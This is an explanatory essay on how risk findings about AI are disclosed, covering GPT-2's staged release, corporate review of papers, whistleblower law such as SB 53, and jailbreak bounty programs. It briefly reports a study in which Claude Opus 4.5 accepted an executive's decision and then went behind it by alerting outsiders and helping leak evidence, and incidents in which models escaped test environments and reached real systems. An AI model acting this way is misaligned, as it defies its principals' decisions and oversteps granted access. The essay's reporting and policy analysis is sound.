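Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. They also rejected the common argument for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything will be published, so they want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make.

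Their analysis supports caution about releasing a voice-cloning tool but offers much less guidance on what a developer should do after discovering that its own model's safeguards fail. It covers deliberate misuse of research and sets aside the other benefits of openness, including outsiders' ability to hold laboratories accountable. An appendix adds that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, a key remedy is to fix the technology, possibly before publication. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or add a filter, which is fairly close to a software patch. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall their copies, so the comparison with locks fits better.

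### Nondisclosure by default at MIRI, 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had already adopted a stricter policy than anything OpenAI tried with GPT-2. MIRI studies how to keep very capable AI systems from acting against human interests. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI worried that some of the ideas needed to make advanced AI safe could also help others build it sooner, a development hazard in Bostrom's sense. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without checking whether each new idea was safe to share.

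MIRI sold no products, so commercial secrecy cannot explain its policy of withholding results, and its researchers gave up the credit that publication would have brought. But other researchers could not check the work or build on it. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders did not learn enough about these honest failures to know which approaches to avoid or try again, a problem that also arises when drug trials go unpublished.

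### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI trained it in four sizes. A model's size is measured roughly by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In February 2019 OpenAI announced all four versions but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate someone by email or mass-produce abuse on social media. It called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

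| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First report on the staged release; a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; software for detecting GPT-2's text |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how the company released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. OpenAI gave four research groups early access through a non-commercial contract, a secure interface or both. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for any of four ideologies.

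Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text generated by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If one post in 100 on a website is artificial, a detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of both artificial and human posts will flag 95 artificial posts and 495 human ones out of every 10,000. About five out of six flagged posts would then be human. OpenAI said a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, the detector would flag about 100 artificial posts and 10 human ones.

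Others replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five such groups. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released OpenGPT-2, a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling. They adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of computing time from Google. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success.

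If releasing the largest model was a mistake, it was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, since several groups held back and one release was enough to undo their restraint. Gokaslan and Cohen, however, argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding it offered little protection, and that language models were the best tool for detecting text from other language models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. In the same article, Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment.

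OpenAI monitored public forums and found no strong evidence of misuse of the model. Some users had discussed misusing it, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the company attributed it to press coverage of its own announcement. OpenAI had created this attention hazard by presenting the model as dangerous. The monitoring could not detect what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private.

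Staged release may have prevented some harm by giving people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The nine-month delay had no comparison case, so it could not show which was true. The second seems more likely, because the students' copy was available for part of that time and no wave of misuse followed. The delay still had some value as practice, because it produced a contract that others could reuse and led a few laboratories to hold back their own largest models for a while.

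OpenAI also controlled the whole experiment, including who got early access and when to stop. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise appear to risk losing their access if they share unflattering results. A staged release also depends on keeping the model secure. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before it released the weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

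With OpenAI's help, the Partnership on AI started a project on publication norms while GPT-2's release was under way. In May 2021 it issued six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work openly, leaders to consider those harms earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. This was reasonable advice for people deciding how to publish a paper, but it gave outsiders no power to publish a risk finding that a company wanted to keep private.

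### The GPT-4 report and the charge of commercial secrecy

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size and design, as well as the hardware, computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important later.

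Critics of this kind of secrecy say that companies use safety to justify withholding what they would withhold anyway. The GPT-4 report is open to this criticism because it does not specify which details were withheld for which reason. The number of parameters would help a competitor plan its own model, but it is hard to see how a criminal could use it. Withholding the training data also spared OpenAI awkward questions, such as whose copyrighted work it had used.

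The strongest defense of withholding is that a company can profit from secrecy and still be right about the danger. Details that help a competitor catch up also let more organizations build powerful models, perhaps with fewer precautions, and a closer race could leave all of them less time for testing. Publishing a training method can therefore be both a competitiveness hazard for OpenAI and a development hazard for everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this argument, since in it a strong scientific insight is most useful to capable groups that would not quite have reached it themselves. OpenAI's record with GPT-2 also counts in its favor, because it released the whole model after finding little evidence of harm. A company using safety as a pretext would have had less reason to do that.

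But GPT-2 was not a product, and by 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models. The reply justifies withholding the training method, and perhaps the amount of computing, but not combining the two reasons, because OpenAI could easily have said which one applied to each omission. The report said OpenAI planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against openness. The plan did not give those advisers any power to publish, so the decision stayed with the company.

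OpenAI was more open about GPT-4's dangers than about how it had built the model. The system card published with the GPT-4 technical report explained that more than 50 outside experts had tested the model, and showed that an early version gave harmful answers about subjects such as dangerous chemicals. This approach discloses a risk without explaining how to cause it, but withholding details of how a model was built also withholds evidence about its safety. Outsiders who do not know what data a model was trained on cannot easily tell whether it passed a test because it is safe or because it had seen the questions.

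In the example of the chatbot that explains chemical weapons when someone uses a certain wording, the wording is a data hazard. If several people know it, the unilateralist's curse is a good reason for each of them to consult the others before publishing. The failure of the safeguard is at most an attention hazard, which shrinks once the company has fixed the problem. The managers' response is an embarrassment hazard for the company and hardly a danger to anyone else.

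It is harder to disclose a finding without revealing the method when readers are skilled. Students at Brown rebuilt GPT-2 from a published description and other people's code, without OpenAI's weights. So someone has to judge how much a description reveals, and to whom. A developer that wants to withhold a passage can be asked whom the passage would help and what it would let them do that they cannot do now. If the answer is too sensitive to publish, an outside reviewer can check it, as happened with the redacted part of Anthropic's 2026 risk report. OpenAI's one-sentence explanation for withholding details of GPT-4 did not include this information for any of them.

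## Findings made by AI company employees, 2020 to 2026

Employees of AI companies see most risk findings first, but they generally have to put a paper through internal review before submitting it to a journal or conference.

### How internal review can stop a paper

Normally a researcher submits a finished draft for review. Reviewers check it for trade secrets and similar problems, then approve it, ask for changes or refuse. In 2020 Google asked for two weeks to do this, according to an email from Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. AI conferences have fixed deadlines, often months apart, so a reviewer who is a few days late can delay a finding by half a year without refusing it.

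The company can also intervene before there is a draft. If researchers have to consult lawyers and publicists before starting on a topic, some will pick an easier one. Reviewers can later ask for gentler wording, and authors who want their paper published will often agree. Even after approving a paper, the company can embargo it or order the authors to withdraw it when they have already submitted it to a conference.

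Some of these checks exist for good reasons, such as protecting users' privacy. But when people responsible for a company's reputation review a paper about the company's faults, the authors cannot easily tell a scientific objection from a commercial one.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review and the Gebru paper, 2020

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) describes internal Google webpages that told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. There were dozens of these subjects, including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Three unnamed Google employees said the policy began in June 2020. Google declined to comment.

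The best-documented case concerns a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube and similar services show people. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. A draft that Reuters saw raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version says that these systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

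The evidence for two other cases is weaker. One unnamed source told Reuters that company reviewers had asked for a softer reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding foreign languages. Another said that authors had cut a passage on legal risks from a paper showing that AI can reproduce personal information and copyrighted text from its training data. Google still published that paper's main result, after more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. If these accounts are right, Google's reviewers allowed the research to be published but wanted the parts that reflected badly on Google softened or removed.

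Four Google researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead the company's AI ethics team, said Google was beginning to interfere with studies of potential harm. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, responded that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI over the previous year.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and bias. That November Google ordered her to retract it.

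In the email that Platformer published, Gebru told colleagues that she had warned the policy and public relations staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, they only asked her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by the following week. Her manager was allowed to read her the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it.

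Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless she received the names of everyone he had consulted and their exact comments, so Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that she had asked to negotiate a last day after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she returned.

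Gebru and Dean could both be right about the timing, because Gebru may have told the policy staff months ahead and still given the formal reviewers only a day. Dean's scientific objections are weak grounds for a retraction, because authors can add missing references and the conference had its own referees to judge the paper's quality. The reviewers' anonymity made matters worse, since Gebru could not tell whether the criticism came from experts or from the public relations team. Reuters could not establish whether her paper went through the "sensitive topics" review. The paper still appeared at a conference in March 2021, which would have been much harder if all its authors had worked for Google.

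### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Resigning frees a researcher from internal review, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements often barred former staff from criticizing the company. These non-disparagement clauses went further than an NDA because they also covered opinions based on public information. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice dated from at least 2019 and came to light in May 2024, after a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and gave the details to Vox.

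OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares. Leaked documents soon appeared to show his signature on papers authorizing it. OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms and to remove them from its exit papers. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that the company said it had reversed the policy. The terms had lasted about five years partly because few people could afford to refuse them.

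In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published the Right to Warn letter. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI. Of the five current employees, four were at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop applying non-disparagement terms to criticism about risk, and would set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would also let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth principle, which went furthest, would let employees publish confidential information about risks without retaliation if the other routes had failed or no adequate process existed.

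William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, are only one kind of confidential information. A company's confidentiality rules may also cover internal discussions, or safety measures that give it no competitive advantage. Many risk findings are of this second kind, so a company could let employees publish those findings and still protect its trade secrets.

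Former staff now criticize AI companies quite freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed some of his claims. One, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The other, Samuel Marks, who also leads a team, said he was speaking for himself.

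An airline would be unlikely to let its safety managers say this in public. But these statements were judgments about the industry, and the break-ins by AI models that Marks cited were already public. An employee who published an unreleased test result would face much greater legal risk.

### Tighter publication rules, 2023 to 2025

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output was reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he felt the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted time for questions that affect the whole industry, and was later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. His complaint is stronger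 evidence than most because he made it under his own name, but it was about general constraints on publishing, and he did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular result.

Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. Toner helped oversee Altman and did not work for him, so an employee could expect less freedom to publish such criticism than she had.

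Reports of changes to publishing at Google DeepMind rely almost entirely on unnamed sources. In 2025, seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

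Most of what Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025) describes is about competition. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing its transformer paper now. Google published that design in 2017, and may reasonably regret it, since its rivals' language models now use the design too. But three former researchers also said that DeepMind was especially reluctant to share papers that made Google's Gemini model look bad beside others. If they are right, DeepMind was using its vetting to protect Gemini's reputation as well as the company's inventions. The seven scientists behind these accounts may not be representative, because they are a small part of a large organization and people unhappy with a policy are more likely to talk to a journalist.

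OpenAI faced a similar accusation that year over research on jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports, citing WIRED's sources, that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Four unnamed sources told WIRED that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over the issue. According to Gizmodo, the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who has long experience in political damage control.

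After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". He argued that because OpenAI was also putting AI into the world, people expected it to take responsibility for the results. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research on such subjects. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

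Kwon's position is respectable for a company that can act on what it learns, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to publish. It could let a company keep unsolved problems secret, and governments most need to hear about those early. The accounts in eWeek, Gizmodo and Futurism don't identify any specific paper that OpenAI blocked, so they are better evidence of pressure on the team than of suppression. Cunningham later joined METR.

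### Unfavorable results that companies publish

AI companies publish some research that makes their products look bad. In July 2026 Anthropic released a study in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic. The assistant found evidence that a new model had failed a safety test and emailed the chief executive, who had decided to launch anyway. It accepted his decision in its reply, but then tried to alert outside researchers and helped a junior employee leak the evidence. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour".

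The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) found that Anthropic's 14,000-word post did not mention that the executive in the scenario was Dario Amodei, a real Anthropic executive. The omission was small, and outsiders could find his name in the transcripts, which Anthropic also published. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, told the Bureau that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to describe language models as very dangerous while presenting itself as the firm best able to manage them. If he is right, a frightening result about AI in general harms Anthropic less than it seems to.

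The same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. These announcements were more damaging because the incidents were real, but they are weaker evidence of voluntary openness, since the organizations whose systems the models entered could have gone public themselves.

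Examples like these cannot show how much a company withholds, however many there are. Suppose one company makes four embarrassing findings in a year and publishes all of them, while another makes 40 and publishes four. An outsider sees four papers from each. The FDA had a list of all the antidepressant trials, but nobody outside an AI company has a list of its internal studies. Leaks and resignations would not distinguish the two companies either, because both could have the same number of them.

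The most informative publication would be about a decision, such as a report that managers had released a model after their own staff warned them about it. A company has little to gain from publishing that, and a safety lesson for the wider field would not make up for the embarrassment. Such a finding is therefore the most likely to need an employee to disclose it without the company's approval, and whether an employee can do so depends on the law.

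### What California law protects

California law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, which include much of what worries AI researchers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes this gap as the most important one.

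SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly closed the gap in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies seldom publish their computing totals, so it is somewhat uncertain which developers the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers that month.

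Any employee of these companies may report a suspected breach of SB 53. A large developer breaks the law if, for example, it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, ignores its own published safety framework or fails to report a serious incident to the state. An engineer who knows a published safety claim is false can therefore tell the attorney general, even if the danger itself breaks no law.

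A narrower group, "covered employees", may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial, and the risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human supervision, which excludes cyberattacks directed by a person.

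| Recipient | Suspected breach of law, any employee | Catastrophic risk without a breach, covered employee | Other legal danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with power to investigate | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| State attorney general | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Federal authority | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| State Office of Emergency Services | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
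| Journalist or the public | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected | Not protected |

The table covers only protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5. Within those limits, SB 53 is fairly strong. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so an NDA cannot block one. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and inform their directors every quarter.

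The law has practical weaknesses. Employees may use the internal channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. If only a small safety team may use the channel, managers can probably guess who wrote a report. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes, though a lawsuit could cost it much more. Contractors and outside evaluators have no clear protection. Legislators dropped outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute.

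AI companies had asked for limits. The San Francisco Public Press reports that they pressed the team of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, to consider the economic harm and bad publicity that could come from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. That concern is fair for disclosure to the public but weaker for reports to the attorney general, whose office can keep trade secrets confidential.

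In the example of the chatbot that explains chemical weapons, an employee finds the flaw and learns that managers shipped the model despite an earlier warning. If she works on the safety team and reasonably believes that the answers could help someone injure more than 50 people, she may tell her manager, the attorney general or a federal authority. If she works on billing and came across the logs by chance, she probably isn't a covered employee and would need evidence of a breach, such as a public statement by the company that its safeguards against chemical weapons worked. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect her in either case if she tells a journalist.

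Her report might also stop at the attorney general's office. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm. A summary could show customers that reports were coming in, but probably not which chatbot was unsafe. The law protects the employee's job but lets the company and the state decide whether to publish what she found.

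### Federal and European routes

Congress has considered a wider law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties. It was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues compared it with other whistleblower laws in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current employees, and let them report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. A company could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected report.

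The bill covers violations of federal law and substantial, specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. But the danger must involve a "failure to appropriately respond", a phrase Gitau and colleagues want to delete because an employer could call almost any response appropriate. They also want to protect people who go public after other routes fail or when a serious danger is imminent. The current text doesn't, so if Congress passed it, employees could report to more officials but would gain no right to publish.

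Employees can already report findings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices statements to investors. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that an informant can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. This route suits cases where a company tells investors its safeguards work but its own tests show otherwise, and it could become more important as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. It doesn't help much when the company has described a danger accurately. When Debevoise wrote, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, and its total whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

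European law comes closer to a right to publish. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects someone who goes public after regulators fail to act in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) cites it as a precedent in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*. However, the directive applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, and each member state applies it through its own legislation. It may not help an engineer whose employer and contract are in California.

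The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest that American insiders might use it if they cannot find an expert official at home. The channel accepts reports from anywhere, but it cannot stop a Californian employer from dismissing an employee who uses it.

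### Whether employees use these channels

There is little good evidence on what AI company staff know about their options. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protections, and people who answer such a survey are likely to be unusually worried. The result suggests that some insiders distrust the government's expertise, but it cannot show how common that view is or whether employees know which channels exist.

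A newer survey may resolve that question. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. Respondents can stay anonymous and don't have to name their employer. This should encourage candor but makes it harder to check who is answering, so AIWI has added questions that only insiders should recognize. AIWI's survey page has no results yet.

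Company policies also differ in who receives internal reports. In answers collected in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies listed recipients including their legal and human resources departments, and in some cases a board committee or an independent third party. An employee has reason to prefer the independent third party, since company lawyers owe their duty to the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

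AIWI has also collected case studies of whistleblowing at AI and large technology companies. Its March 2026 database holds 22, of which only six name the whistleblower, according to AIWI's *Publications*. In all six, including Gebru's, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI found that some change at the company followed. Reports that change nothing are less likely to become known, so these six famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. They are still evidence against the idea that insiders rush to the press, since even the people best known for going public went to their employers first.

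## Flaws found by outside researchers, 2024 to 2026

Outside researchers don't need an employer's permission to publish, but they usually need an account with the company whose model they are testing. Many look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The terms of service of most popular AI systems forbid this, whatever the motive.

### Account bans and the 2024 safe-harbor proposal

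In March 2024, 23 researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, did this most often. One of the 23, the artist Reid Southen, had co-written an article alleging plagiarism in Midjourney's images, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the bans soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

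An account ban can end more than one study, because researchers often need the same account for the rest of their work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who pick milder topics, wait to see what happens to others who publish first, or share results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already do such research. It leaves out anyone the terms of service scared off completely, so it may well understate the problem.

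In the United States, companies can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over unauthorized access to a computer, and under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over breaking digital locks on copyrighted work. OpenAI had already alleged that the *New York Times*'s tests of its model amounted to hacking, in an attempt to get part of the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed.

The proposal asked for two commitments. Under the legal one, a company would waive the terms that forbid testing and promise not to sue anyone who followed its published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith, so a researcher could defend her conduct in court. The promise would cover only civil claims, so it could not protect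 a researcher from criminal charges if, for example, a test produced illegal images.

The technical commitment was to stop closing researchers' accounts, which is harder because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by those they approve. The company could also review bans afterwards through an open appeals process. Vetting by outsiders protects better against favoritism, but as Longpre and colleagues concede, the company would still choose which outsiders to trust and could leave out its critics.

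OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic has kept the clause criticized most in the proposal. The May 2026 policy for its main bounty program, which covers its code and infrastructure, promises not to sue people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". The program also excludes jailbreaks, so someone who jailbreaks a Claude model cannot be sure the promise applies.

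### A standard flaw report and a coordination center

*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addressed what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposed a standard report, broader disclosure programs and better ways of passing reports to everyone affected. Its 34 authors came from 24 organizations and included security specialists, lawyers, and employees of Google and Microsoft.

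The process starts with the researcher filling in an AI flaw report. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list its main fields:

- the system and the time of the test
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies it violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is

If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answer appears. Software bugs usually behave the same way every time, but a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in 50, an engineer who tries the question 20 times has a 67 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and may dismiss the report as a false alarm. If the report includes the rate, she can calculate that she needs about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the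 flaw.

The researcher then sends the report to the developer's disclosure program. The proposal recommends that each program have a proper submission system, since many companies offer only an email address. Researchers should be able to stay anonymous and still talk to the developer while it reproduces and repairs the flaw. The program should accept reports of safety problems as well as security bugs, and protect anyone who follows its rules from liability.

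A flaw in one model often exists in others, so the report would also go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass it to other developers, to companies that build products on their models, to websites that host models and to government agencies. After a delay, the center would tell the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time.

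That last power matters most for independence, because a developer that has to ask the center for more time no longer controls the date. Nobody has given a center this authority, and the group could only recommend it. Nadine Farid Johnson, a co-author and policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also recommends that governments prioritize buying systems that third parties have evaluated. A large government customer could probably persuade a reluctant developer to take part sooner than a group of academics could.

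### What the developers' channels allow

Anthropic opened a bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). It was one of several AI companies that had promised the White House they would make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Researchers had to apply, and the top reward was $15,000. By March 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

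The table compares the main routes for reporting jailbreaks in 2026. The rows on Anthropic draw mostly on its own pages. The other rows, and the terms of Anthropic's cyber channel, come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August critique of these programs.

| Channel | What it accepts | NDA | Who grades severity | Right to publish | Right to tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats, from approved applicants | Yes | Anthropic, by an internal rubric | Only with consent, even after a fix | Not clearly |
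| Anthropic, biology form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats, from anyone | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, from anyone | No | Anthropic, with a public draft scale | Yes, once timing is agreed | Yes |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from approved applicants | Yes | OpenAI, by an unpublished rubric | Only with consent | Not clearly |
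| Google | No jailbreak program; feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bounty; an email address instead | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure program | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it, but very little else. Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely, without further obligation to the participants. A participant could find a serious failure, see it fixed and later read about it in an Anthropic paper without ever having been free to mention it.

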